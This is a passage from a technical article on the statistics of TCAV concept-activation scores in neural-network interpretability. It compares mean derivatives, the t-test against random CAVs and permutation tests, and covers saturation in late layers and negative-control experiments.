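The mean derivative separates "striped" from "grassy" and gives "blurred" a sensible score of 0. But opposite effects cancel, so "dusty" also gets 0. A few extreme pictures can also determine the mean, as they do for "fenced". A histogram of the derivatives would show both problems.

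The mean also needs the right significance test. A one-sample t-test against zero would still treat "striped" and "grassy" alike, because dividing every derivative by 1,000 shrinks the mean and the standard error equally and leaves t unchanged. Random CAVs from the same layer provide a scale for comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that their mean derivatives scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean for "striped" is then 36 standard deviations from zero, and the mean for "grassy" is 0.04 standard deviations from zero.

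The positive share of total magnitude, the score in Captum's documentation, is the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the sum of all the absolute values. This corrects the score for "fenced", which drops from 0.9 to 0.03. It doesn't correct the score for "grassy", because multiplying all the derivatives by a constant leaves the share unchanged. It also has the same ceiling, because the share is 1 whenever no derivative is negative.

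Captum's code returns the mean derivative instead. A user can tell which of the two a given version computes by adding the magnitudes for a concept and its contrast set, since shares add up to 1 and means computed along opposite vectors add up to 0. The sample output in the documentation shows magnitudes of 0.6613 and 0.3387, which add up to 1, as expected for shares.

The mean derivative that Captum returns is also proportional to the length of the CAV, which has no effect on the signs. TCAV defines the CAV as a vector of length 1, but Captum's default classifier passes on its raw weights without rescaling them. In a support vector machine with no examples inside its margin, the length of the weight vector is 1 divided by the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Halving that distance doubles the mean, so a concept can look more important just because it is harder to tell apart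 from random pictures. Dividing the mean by the length of the weight vector corrects this.

ICS also has weaknesses. It depends on the choice of baseline, and Schrouff and colleagues sometimes got scores below 0.1% in wide layers with few concept pictures. Using synthetic pictures of coloured bars, they measured how much higher a concept scores in a model that uses it than in one that does not. This gap shrank from 45% to 15% when they reduced the number of training pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1.

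### The rescaled derivative in CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues could not use the count of positive derivatives for their benchmark of edited restaurant reviews, because the count describes a whole class and they needed a prediction for each review. They used the raw derivative for each possible rating instead, citing the remark by Kim and colleagues about magnitudes. They passed the derivatives through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, because the derivatives came from logits while the true effects were differences between probabilities.

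The function reintroduces a ceiling, so a derivative of 3 becomes 0.995 and a derivative of 30 becomes 1.000. The layer's arbitrary scale also affects the results again, because it determines which concepts end up near the ceiling.

Abraham and colleagues measured errors in direction using cosine distance, which is 0 when the predicted and true changes across the ratings point the same way, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposite. They tested four language models, each with two, three and five rating classes. TCAV's average error was between 0.99 and 1.02 in all twelve settings, no better than random guessing.

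Errors in size varied more. The table shows these errors for BERT, and lower is better. The baseline finds a different review with the desired aspects.

| Rating classes | Random guess | TCAV with tanh | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

With five classes, TCAV did worse than random guessing for all four models.

This does not show that magnitudes are useless. Abraham and colleagues trained each CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that do not, so reviews that praised the food and reviews that criticized it were on the same side of the boundary. The CAV's direction is therefore closer to "mentions the food" than to "praises the food". TCAV also had no information about which way an edit went. If its prediction is right for a change from bad food to good, the same prediction is wrong for the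 reverse change, and the two cosine distances average exactly 1. If the benchmark contains similar numbers of both kinds of edit and the derivative barely differs between them, the error should be about 1 however good the CAV is.

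## Why the t-test against random concepts passes too easily

The t-test in the released code compares a concept's scores with those of random CAVs, so its result depends on how random CAVs score. They average 0.5 in the long run, but a single random CAV can score anywhere from 0 to 1, and in some layers most of them score close to 0 or 1. The t-test checks only whether a concept's average differs from the random average, so a concept can pass even if an ordinary random direction would have scored just as far from 0.5.

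### How random directions score

An idealised random CAV is an isotropic vector v, meaning that it is equally likely to point in any direction. The gradients of the class output at the m class images are g₁, …, gₘ. Image i counts toward T if gᵢ · v > 0, which is true for half of all directions. If the images were independent, T would behave like the share of heads in m coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √(1/(4m)), or 0.05 for 100 images.

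The images are independent only if their gradients are unrelated, because the same v scores all of them. Two images with nearly parallel gradients almost always get the same sign. To find out how often two images both count, look at the plane that contains their gradients. Only the part of v in that plane affects the two signs, and it is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. The directions that make one image count fill half a circle. If the angle between the gradients is θ, the two half circles overlap in an arc of π − θ, out of a full circle of 2π. With c = cos θ, the probability that both images count is

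(π − θ) / (2π) = 1/4 + arcsin(c) / (2π)

Two independent images would both count with probability 1/4. The excess, arcsin(c)/(2π), is the covariance between them, and the variance of T is the average covariance over all pairs of images:

Var(T) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ arcsin(cᵢⱼ) / (2π)

The sum includes each image paired with itself, where c = 1 and the term is 1/4. If all the other pairs have the same cosine c, this becomes

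Var(T) = 1/(4m) + (1 − 1/m) × arcsin(c) / (2π)

The first term shrinks as the analyst adds class images, but the second does not. At c = 0.5, the arcsine is π/6 and the second term approaches 1/12, so the standard deviation stays near 0.29 no matter how many zebra images the analyst uses.

The shape of the distribution also follows from c. Signs depend only on the direction of v, so v can be replaced by a list of independent normal random numbers, which also has no preferred direction. Each image's sensitivity, divided by the length of its gradient, is then √c Z + √(1 − c) eᵢ, where Z is a standard normal number common to all the images and eᵢ is a separate one for each image. With many images,

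T = Φ(Z √(c / (1 − c)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. At c = 0.5 this is Φ(Z), which is uniform: a random direction is as likely to score 0.05 or 0.95 as 0.5. For smaller c the scores bunch around 0.5, and for larger c they pile up at the two ends. Schnoor and colleagues derive the same family of distributions for a different quantity, their smooth score for one image when the CAV is noisy. It too passes through a uniform distribution on its way from one peak to two.

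The table applies these formulas to 100 class images. The last column gives the number of independent images that would produce the same standard deviation.

| Cosine between gradients | Standard deviation of T | Random directions scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Equivalent independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | almost none | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | under 1% | 14 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 3% | 6 |
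| 0.5 | 0.29 | 20% | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 67% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 1 |

A score between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a score reaches this limit only if it is 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

### Random scores near the output

The bottom row of the table describes a network that is linear from the chosen layer onwards. The logit is then w · a + b for some fixed w and b, and its gradient is w at every image. Any direction not at right angles to w therefore raises the logit for all the class images or lowers it for all of them, so it scores exactly 1 or 0.

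Pfau and colleagues found that their own score, RCAV, which also counts signs, moved steadily further from its neutral value in later layers. They attributed this to the rest of the network becoming closer to linear, and noted that when the rest of the network is linear, any fixed CAV gets the most extreme score possible. A high score in a late layer may therefore reflect the layer more than the concept.

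The released code does not quite reach the limit, because it differentiates the loss instead of the logit. In the last layer, the gradient therefore also depends on which other classes the network assigns high probability. Suppose that each zebra picture has a different runner-up class and that the classes' weight vectors are equally long and at right angles. The gradient at each picture then points along the zebra weights minus the runner-up's weights. Any two of these gradients have a cosine of 0.5, which spreads the scores of random concepts uniformly between 0 and 1. Pictures with the same runner-up have a cosine of 1, so in practice the spread is likely to be wider. With only two classes, all the gradients point the same way and every score is again 0 or 1.

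Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, applied TCAV at this end of the network. They chose the dense layer just before the softmax to capture the concepts that matter most to the final classification. SPACE cuts patches out of a class's images, groups similar patches into concepts and scores each concept with TCAV. For a network that detects cracks in concrete, two runs of SPACE each found one concept, which showed cracks, scored 1.0 and was statistically significant. An older method, ACE, produced many concepts, over 48% of which scored 0.0.

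If only linear steps separate that layer from the logit, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1, and half of all random directions would also score 1.0. The network may well use the cracks, since the images contain little else, but the perfect score shows only that the directional derivative was positive. The highest ACE score, 0.61, would then have to be an average over CAVs that scored 1 and CAVs that scored 0.

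At c = 0.9, only 7% of random directions score between 0.4 and 0.6. With a linear remainder none do, and the average is 0.5 because half of the directions score 1 and half score 0. Posada-Moreno and colleagues instead explain the expected random score of 0.5 as a concept that affects half of the images positively and the other half negatively, which would be right if the gradients were unrelated.

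### Real random CAVs have preferred directions

Real random CAVs are not isotropic. The simplest kind of CAV, which Wenkmann and Garreau call the difference of means, is the average activation of the concept pictures minus the average activation of the random pictures. They report that the usual methods produce very similar CAVs. A random CAV of this kind is the difference between the average activations of two sets of ordinary pictures, so it tends to point along the directions in which the activations of ordinary pictures differ most.

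The derivation still works if the cosine is replaced by the correlation between the two sensitivities:

ρᵢⱼ = gᵢᵀΣgⱼ / √(gᵢᵀΣgᵢ × gⱼᵀΣgⱼ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the random CAVs, and the formula for Var(T) holds as long as their distribution is close to normal. In an invented example, two images have the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so c = 0. If the standard deviation of the random CAVs is three times as large along the first axis as along the second, then ρ = (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A class full of such pairs would have widely scattered random scores, although the plain cosines suggest little scatter.

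Pfau and colleagues found support for this when they tested the same concepts against two null distributions, one from uniformly random vectors and one from CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The uniform vectors led to more rejections, which means that the shuffled CAVs produced more extreme scores. The isotropic formula therefore explains why random scores scatter so widely, but finding the actual spread in a layer requires training random CAVs and looking at their scores.

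### A difference in means is not a place in the tail

With R concept runs and R random CAVs, the two-sample test statistic is

t = √R × (T̄ − T̄₀) / √(s² + s₀²)

where T̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the concept scores, and T̄₀ and s₀ are those of the random scores. Everything to the right of √R settles down to a fixed value as the number of runs grows, and √R keeps growing. Any difference between the two long-run means, however small, eventually becomes significant.

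Suppose a concept's scores have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the random scores are uniformly distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.29.

| Runs in each group | t | p-value | Random directions at least as far from 0.5 as 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 90% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 500 | 3.7 | 0.0003 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.0000003 | 90% |

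With 10 runs the analyst reports no effect, and with 500 runs a highly significant one, although the network and the concept are the same. In every row, the score of 0.55 is 0.17 standard deviations from the random mean, and nine out of ten random directions are at least as far from that mean. The test against a fixed 0.5 needs fewer runs to reach p < 0.05, only 18, because it ignores the random scatter.

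The t-test checks whether two long-run averages are equal, and its p-value for 500 runs is correct. The last column shows whether stripes matter more than an arbitrary direction. That column doesn't depend on R, although more random CAVs make it more precise.

The analyst chooses the number of runs, R, which in practice ranges from two to 500. For the same difference and scatter, t is about 16 times as large with 500 runs as with two.

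The two measures sometimes agree. If the class images have unrelated gradients, the scores of random directions over 100 images have a standard deviation of 0.05. If a concept scores 0.65 on average with the same standard deviation, ten runs give t = 6.7, and fewer than 1 in 200 random directions score as far from 0.5. The t-test is most misleading when the gradients are similar.

Pfau and colleagues reject the t-test because the null scores are not normally distributed and because the test underestimates their variance. The second problem is the serious one, because the test divides the variance by R and so uses the uncertainty of the mean random score, which is much smaller than the spread of the scores. Non-normality does little harm with many runs, since the average of 500 scores is close to normal even when the individual scores are uniformly distributed or are all either 0 or 1.

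With a linear remainder, this makes the test nearly empty. Suppose a concept's CAV has a positive sign in every run, so that it always scores 1, while half of the random CAVs score 1 and half score 0. The formula then reduces to

t = √(R − 1)

With Welch's test, 10 runs give t = 3 and p = 0.015, and 30 runs give t = 5.4 and p of about 0.00001. Any CAV with a stable sign passes, whatever it represents. But every random direction also scores either 0 or 1. A test based on how many random directions score at least as far from 0.5 would give a p-value of 1 for any single CAV, so in such a layer the score is a problem as well as the t-test.

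### Why more runs are not more evidence about the concept

Dividing by R is legitimate if each run provides new evidence, which it does in one limited sense. Wenkmann and Garreau treat the concept pictures as fixed and the random pictures as the only source of chance. If each run uses a separate random set, the scores are then independent, and the variance of their average over R runs is the variance of a single score divided by R. The average therefore estimates very precisely how this particular set of concept pictures scores.

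The t-test does not measure how another set of striped pictures would score, because every run reuses the same concept set. A quirk of those 30 or 50 pictures affects every CAV in the same way, so adding runs does not average it out.

Even random pictures wrongly labelled as a concept can get a mean TCAV score far from 0.5. With difference-of-means CAVs, a network that is linear after the chosen layer, and random sets of the same size as the "concept" set, a run scores 1 if the "concept" pictures have a higher average logit than that run's random pictures, and 0 otherwise. A "concept" set that happens to have an unusually high average logit therefore scores 1 in most runs, and one with an unusually low average scores 0 in most. Across random choices of the "concept" set, the mean TCAV score over many runs is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

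The null hypothesis of equal means is therefore false for almost any set of pictures, including this meaningless one, and a test with enough runs will detect that. At a nominal level of 5%, the two-sample t-test calls the meaningless concept significant about 26% of the time with 10 runs and about 88% of the time with 500. (These are calculated rates for this idealised case, in which the random CAVs are independent of one another.)

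The t-test treats the mean of 500 concept scores as having a standard error of at most 0.02, but across different sets of random pictures that mean has a standard deviation of 0.29. The mean of three independent scores of 0 or 1 would have the same spread, so 500 runs with one concept set provide about as much evidence on whether the concept is special as three runs with three different sets.

Schnoor and colleagues describe a version of the repeated procedure that avoids this problem. It divides both the concept pictures and the random pictures into separate groups and trains one CAV per group, so the runs share no training pictures. However, 30 concept pictures yield only ten groups of three, and a CAV trained on three pictures is very noisy. An analyst with several separately collected concept sets could instead average the runs within each set and compare those averages. Five sets would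 then count as five observations, even with 100 runs each.

The runs also share their class images. A score of 0.55 on 100 zebra images means that 55 of them had a positive derivative. Even if the images were independent draws, another 100 could easily give 50 or 60. The t-test does not account for this uncertainty because every run uses the same images.

Random sets may overlap too. In their image experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau draw up to 300 random pictures per CAV, with replacement, from a pool of 1,000. At 300 draws, about a quarter of the pictures in one set also appear in any other set. They train 50 CAVs at a time, so each picture in the pool appears 15 times on average. Overlap makes the runs' results more similar than they would be with fresh pictures, which lowers the measured scatter and raises t.

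The control group can have the same weakness. Nicolson and colleagues train random CAVs on pairs of random sets. Thirty sets can form 435 pairs, but many pairs share a set. For difference-of-means CAVs, the vector from set A to set C is the vector from A to B plus the vector from B to C. All 435 vectors are therefore linear combinations of 29 of them, and a t-test that treats them as 435 independent observations overstates how much information they provide about random directions.

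### Reproducible is not the same as relevant

If the scores agree across runs, the concept set produces CAVs that point in much the same direction, whichever random pictures it is contrasted with. That direction may still represent something other than the concept. For example, if the striped pictures are all close-ups of fabric and the random ones are ordinary photographs, every run can find a direction that mixes stripes with "close-up", because both features distinguish the striped pictures from the random ones.

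Posada-Moreno and colleagues criticise ACE for a mismatch of this kind. ACE builds its concepts from cut-out patches that it pads and enlarges, but contrasts them with complete images. They warn that the test may then measure the importance of the padding and enlargement. In the data on cracked concrete, most ACE concepts that contained cracks scored close to 0, as though cracks counted against the class "cracked", which they attribute to the way ACE cuts out, pads and resizes its patches. More runs with the mismatched sets would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. SPACE makes its random pictures in the same way as its concept pictures, which removes this particular difference.

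A TCAV score can also be stable across runs even if the network does not use the direction. If the rest of the network is linear and the CAV is a difference of means, a score of 1 means that the concept pictures have a higher average zebra logit than the random pictures. Almost any group of similar pictures will have an average logit somewhat above or below that of ordinary photographs, and if this difference is large compared with the variation between random sets, it recurs in every run.

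### The case for the t-test as a filter

One defense of the t-test is that it was meant as a first filter, not a measure of importance. Kim and colleagues introduced it to weed out meaningless CAVs by checking whether their scores are consistent. On this view, the test should remove CAVs that depend on which random set was drawn, and the analyst should judge the rest by other means.

This is a fair account of the motive, but Kim and colleagues go further in the same passage and say that if the test rejects a score of 0.5, the concept can be considered related to the class prediction "in a significant way". Later users have adopted that reading. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), which applies TCAV to a network that analyses recordings of brain activity, concludes that concepts that pass the test relate to the predicted class.

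The test is only partly effective even as a filter for stability. It rejects a CAV whose sign is close to a coin flip, because the scores fall above and below 0.5 equally often and so average out. But the test becomes less strict as the number of runs, R, grows. With 30 runs, a CAV that scores 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the other 40% has a t of about 0.8 and fails. With 500 runs, t is 3.2 and the CAV passes with p of about 0.001, even though it scored 0 in 200 of those runs.

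The filter can also remove stable CAVs. If a concept raises the logit in half of the class images and lowers it in the rest, it can score 0.5 in every run. The filter then removes it because its mean score equals that of the random concepts, even if its direction is perfectly reproducible and its effects are large. To check stability, an analyst could report how often the runs fall on the same side of 0.5, or measure the angles between their CAVs.

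Some evidence suggests that passing scores are more than noise. Nicolson and colleagues measured how well significant scores for the same concept and class agree across layers, from 0 if the layers are evenly split to 1 if every layer puts the concept on the same side of the random mean. Agreement averaged 0.84 on a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 image classifier. If the side were a coin flip in each of six layers, the average would be 0.31. However, every layer uses the same concept pictures, so a difference in how those pictures were made could also produce agreement.

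The filter's best-known success is the original zebra experiment, where it removed a high score for "dotted" in one GoogLeNet layer. Pfau and colleagues later reconstructed two of the original experiments with the same network, and every result passed the t-test. They may not have tested the same layer, and their CAVs contrast each concept with other concepts instead of random pictures, so their findings don't refute the original result. But the findings suggest that the test's ability to filter depends heavily on the set-up.

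## Permutation tests as a replacement

A permutation test compares the concept's score with the individual scores of meaningless CAVs instead of their average score. The analyst makes those CAVs by shuffling the labels on the concept and contrast pictures. Pfau and colleagues proposed this test in 2021 as part of RCAV, their variant of TCAV that takes a finite step instead of a derivative.

### The procedure

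1. Pool the n concept pictures and the N contrast pictures, and record their activations at the chosen layer.
2. Train a CAV with the true labels and compute its score T on the class images.
3. Shuffle the labels, so that n pictures picked at random from the pool become the "concept" and the rest become the contrast set.
4. Train a new CAV on the shuffled labels, with the same classifier and settings, and compute its score on the same class images.
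5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are B shuffled scores.
6. Report the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one.

Pfau and colleagues write the last step as

p = (1/B) Σᵢ 1(|Tᵢ − 0.5| ≥ |T − 0.5|)

where Tᵢ is the score of the i-th shuffled CAV and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. They used 500 shuffles.

Suppose "striped" scores 0.9, and 40 of 500 shuffled CAVs score at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Then p = 40/500 = 0.08. With 5,000 shuffles, about 400 would be that extreme, and p would still be about 0.08. More shuffles make the p-value more precise, but they don't drive it toward zero as more runs do in the t-test.

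The permutation test is also valid for a "concept" made of randomly chosen pictures, for which the t-test usually gives a significant result if there are enough runs. The true labels of these pictures are just one more random labelling, so a permutation test at a level of 0.05 rejects the null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

The real score and the shuffled scores have to come from the same calculation. If the real score is an average over 30 runs, each shuffled score must also be an average over 30 runs, because such an average varies less than the score of a single CAV.

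Shuffling labels does not help if a t-test follows, because the test is the same as before and only the source of the random CAVs has changed. For example, *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) trained 50 random CAVs per layer on 1,000 skin images with random labels, then used a t-test to compare their scores with those of the concept's 20 CAVs.

### P-values of exactly zero

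If no shuffled score is as extreme as the real one, Pfau and colleagues' formula returns p = 0. This is impossible for a correct permutation p-value, because the true labelling is itself one of the possible labellings. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, discuss the usual correction. With b as the number of shuffled scores at least as extreme as the real one,

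p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

Under the null hypothesis, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. Without ties, the chance that it is among the b + 1 most extreme is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1). With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

For a single test, the correction hardly matters. Rejecting whenever b/500 is at most 0.05 gives a false positive rate of 26/501, or 5.2%. P-values of zero are a bigger problem with many tests, because they stay significant however strict the level. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. A TCAV study with many concepts and layers runs the same risk on a smaller scale, and it also needs more shuffles.

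*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in this field, recommends the corrected formula for interpretability methods in general. It notes that the formula controls false positives for any number of shuffles B, but that with 20 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048.

Analysts can save computing time by ending a permutation test early. Pfau and colleagues stop shuffling once enough extreme scores have appeared to rule out a significant result, so stopping doesn't change the test's conclusion. They report that RCAV ran four times as fast as TCAV on average.

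### Sharks and aprons

Pfau and colleagues ran negative controls, which are cases where a sound method should find nothing. They tested colours on the class "apron" and textures on the class "great white shark", using GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran the tests on five layers spread evenly through the network. With four colours and three textures, this makes 20 colour tests and 15 texture tests, which fits all the percentages they report.

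| Share of tests significant | Colour for apron | Texture for shark |
|---|---|---|
| RCAV, before Bonferroni correction | 5% | 13% |
| RCAV, after correction | 0% | 0% |
| TCAV, before correction | 100% | 100% |
| TCAV, after correction | 100% | 100% |

The difference between TCAV and RCAV is too large to be due to chance, but the estimates for RCAV are rough. If the counts above are right, 13% is two rejections in 15 tests. Fifteen independent tests with a false positive rate of 5% would produce two or more rejections 17% of the time, so the result is compatible with a correct test, but also with a rate well above 5%. The tests are also not independent, because the layers belong to one network and share concept images.

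RCAV and TCAV differ in both their scores and their tests. Pfau and colleagues therefore combined each score with three tests on the shark textures, without correcting for multiple tests. The "uniform random" test uses the permutation formula, but replaces the shuffled CAVs with vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction.

| Test | With RCAV's score | With TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
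| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Uniform random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the test. With RCAV's score, replacing the t-test with the permutation test reduces rejections from 93% to 13%. Keeping the t-test and changing only the score reduces them from 100% to 93%. The middle row shows that comparing single scores is not enough if the random directions are unrealistic.

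A permutation test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, whatever score it uses. The 60% is possible because the null hypothesis here, that the labels on the pictures are interchangeable, is false. Striped pictures differ from dotted and zigzagged ones, and TCAV's score evidently picked up some of that difference. RCAV's score did so less often, which could mean that it is less sensitive to irrelevant directions in particular or less sensitive to everything.

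Calling these rejections false positives assumes that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises sharks. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether it does. They chose pairs that looked unrelated, and "apron" was the first class in ImageNet's label order that seemed to have nothing to do with colour. But photographs of sharks often show rippled water, so texture might matter. The researchers considered using an untrained network, for which the right answer is known, but CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks and the result might not carry over to trained ones.

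A test that never rejects would also score 0% on negative controls. Pfau and colleagues reconstructed two experiments by Kim and colleagues, and RCAV gave significant results in some layers but not in others. This shows that RCAV can reject, but again there is no known answer to compare its results with.

### Testing the concept classifier first

Schrouff and colleagues use permutation in two stages. The first stage checks whether the layer encodes the concept. They make 100 bootstrap resamples, which are training sets drawn with replacement from the original pictures, and train a CAV on each. For every resample they also train ten CAVs on shuffled labels. The concept passes if fewer than 5% of the shuffled CAVs classify held-out pictures as well as the real ones do.

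The second stage compares the sensitivities from the 100 real CAVs with those from the 1,000 shuffled CAVs, either for a whole class or for one image, to test whether the score differs from chance. Schrouff and colleagues apply the same procedure to ICS.

The first stage removes directions that cannot recognise their own concept in new pictures. In a network trained to tell red bars from green ones, CAVs for bar orientation reached an AUC of only 51% to 59%. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random concept picture above a random contrast picture, so 50% is guessing. But a mediocre classifier can pass this stage, as the CAV for perceived race in the basketball experiment did with an accuracy of only about 75%.

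Passing the first stage also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, so the second stage is necessary. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), which represents a concept as a region of activation space instead of a direction, applies a permutation test to the concept classifier. A significant result on that test is evidence only that the network encodes the concept.

The bootstrap complicates the p-value. Ten shuffles of a single resample can't give a corrected p-value below 1/11, so the analyst has to pool shuffles from different resamples, even though those resamples reuse the same pictures. A resample also contains copies of some pictures, which always have the same label under the true labels but can get opposite labels when shuffled. If one copy lands in the training set and another in the held-out set, the real CAV's score is inflated because it is tested on a picture used to train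 it. Setting the held-out pictures aside before resampling prevents this.

### When labels are exchangeable

A permutation test makes no assumption about the shape of the null distribution. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for finding neurons associated with concepts, uses permutation tests because parametric tests usually need much stronger assumptions. Permutation tests do require exchangeable labels, meaning that shuffling the labels does not change the joint distribution of the data if the null hypothesis is true. In TCAV, labels are exchangeable if all n + N pictures are independent draws from one source.

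Related pictures violate this condition. Suppose the 30 striped pictures are ten crops from each of three photographs. The true labelling keeps all the crops of a photograph together, but shuffling splits them up. The real CAV then depends on the particular features of three photographs, while the shuffled CAVs average over many more, so the test can reject the null hypothesis too often. Shuffling whole photographs instead of crops solves the problem.

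Two recent studies of other classifiers shuffle in groups like this. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether models of brain recordings can identify dementia. It shuffles the diagnoses between participants and, in its main analysis, gives every segment of a participant's recording the same shuffled label. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses a language model's activations to classify how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. It swaps the labels at random within each scenario, applying the same swap to every item.

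Any choice that depends on the true labels has to be repeated for each shuffle. In one of its tests, *Same Evidence, Different Target* repeats the entire tuning of its classifier in each of 1,000 permutations. Pfau and colleagues suggest choosing the layer and concept set so that the shuffled scores vary little and the CAV is accurate. Choosing for low variation is safe because it doesn't depend on which labelling is the true one, but accuracy does, so an analyst who picks the layer with the most accurate CAV must pick again after every shuffle.

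The same goes for reporting only the strongest result. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) looks for the feature of a language model whose activity differs most between two groups of texts. The largest difference was 31.55. The paper compares this with the largest difference in each of 200 shuffles, which averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

Forcing every shuffle to split the striped pictures evenly between the two groups makes the test invalid. An analyst might want to do this because a shuffle of 50 striped and 50 random pictures typically puts 27 or 28 striped pictures in one group and 22 or 23 in the other, so the shuffled CAV still points slightly toward or away from stripes. But Hemerik and Goeman (2014) explain in *Exact testing with random permutations* that the allowed shuffles must form a group in the mathematical sense, so that carrying out two of them in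 a row always gives another allowed shuffle. Even splits don't meet this requirement, because two in a row can restore the original labels, which are not evenly split. Hemerik and Goeman warn that such "balanced" permutations produce too many false positives.

### What a rejection proves

The null hypothesis is that the concept pictures and the contrast pictures come from the same distribution. The analyst usually knows this is false, having chosen the concept pictures because they differ from the others. A significant result means that the difference between the two sets affects the score unusually strongly, but the sets may differ in more than the concept.

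In the earlier example, where the striped pictures are all close-ups of fabric, shuffling spreads the close-ups over both groups. The shuffled CAVs therefore contain little of the "close-up" direction, while the real CAV contains all of it. If the zebra logit responds to close-ups, the real score can differ enough from the shuffled scores to give a small p-value even if stripes have no effect. The p-value is correct because the labels do affect the score, but it would be a mistake to attribute that effect to stripes.

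Matching the contrast pictures to the concept pictures in everything except the concept would solve this. Pfau and colleagues partly do this by contrasting each texture with other textures from the same dataset. In the dementia study, one model separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy participants with an AUC of 0.836, compared with an average of 0.503 for shuffled labels. None of the 100 shuffles did as well as the true labels, so p = 1/101, or 0.0099. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* cautions that such a result does not rule out confounding.

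Shuffling labels is also only one of several ways to build a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* keeps the labels and randomises the network's weights instead. It trained classifiers on BERT's activations to tell positive from negative film reviews. The classifiers did far better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them in any layer from classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. A classifier trained on shuffled labels does little better than guessing, so a permutation test would probably have found every layer significant. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but much of it was already in the words, so such a result would be weak evidence about what BERT learned.

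### Why saturation removes the power of the test

When the rest of the network is linear, every CAV scores 0 or 1, so every shuffled score is as extreme as the real one. This gives b = B and

p = (B + 1) / (B + 1) = 1

for every concept, however strongly the network relies on it. The t-test passes almost everything in such a layer, and the permutation test passes nothing. (RCAV uses the class probability, which depends on the other classes too, so with more than two classes its scores need not be completely saturated.)

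Breaking the ties at random doesn't help. Hemerik and Goeman describe a randomised p-value that counts each tie as a fraction u, drawn at random between 0 and 1. When every score is tied, the p-value equals u, so the test rejects 5% of the time whether or not the network uses the concept.

Partial saturation also limits the test. The table shows the smallest p-value any concept can get, which is that of a perfect score, T = 1, with unlimited shuffles. It uses the earlier model of random scores, in which the sensitivities of all pairs of class images are equally correlated.

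| Correlation between images | Smallest p-value, 10 class images | Smallest p-value, 100 class images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the smallest possible p-value is 2/(m + 1), so a concept cannot be significant at the 0.05 level with fewer than 39 class images. At a correlation of 0.9, even 100 images are far too few.

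A strong concept can also push the scores in its own null distribution toward 0 and 1. Suppose a CAV is the difference of means between 50 pictures of a concept such as stripes and 50 random pictures. Shuffling the labels usually splits the striped pictures unevenly, which leaves about a tenth of the full difference between the two sets, in either direction. If stripes change the logit much more than the other differences between pictures do, this tenth is enough to determine the sign of most sensitivities. The shuffled CAVs then score near 0 or 1, just like the real one, even though the real effect is about ten times as large, because the score counts the signs of the sensitivities and doesn't depend on their size.

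A permutation test works with any statistic, so the remedy is to use a score that keeps the magnitudes of the directional derivatives. If the part of the network after the chosen layer is linear, the mean derivative equals w · v, where w is the gradient of the logit and v is the CAV. This value varies between CAVs, so the real value can stand out from the shuffled ones. The smooth score of Schnoor and colleagues also uses magnitudes and could also work, unless its curve is so steep that it saturates too.

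Saturation makes non-significant results hard to interpret, especially in late layers. Pfau and colleagues interpret the layers where RCAV finds significance as those that encode a concept most meaningfully, but a layer can also fail the test because its shuffled scores are too extreme for any score to stand out from them.

Too little data can hide an effect in the same way. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removes a concept from BERT's activations and uses 500 shuffles to test whether any trace is left. On one dataset, the test found a trace in none of 20 samples of 1,000 examples, but in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000.

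## Significant scores for concepts the model does not use

In the shark and apron experiments, no one knew whether the model used the concepts being tested. Other researchers have trained networks for which this is known, and in several of them TCAV gave extreme or significant scores to concepts that barely affect the output.

### Three null hypotheses

An analyst who calls a TCAV result significant may mean that it rules out any of three null hypotheses.

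| Null hypothesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
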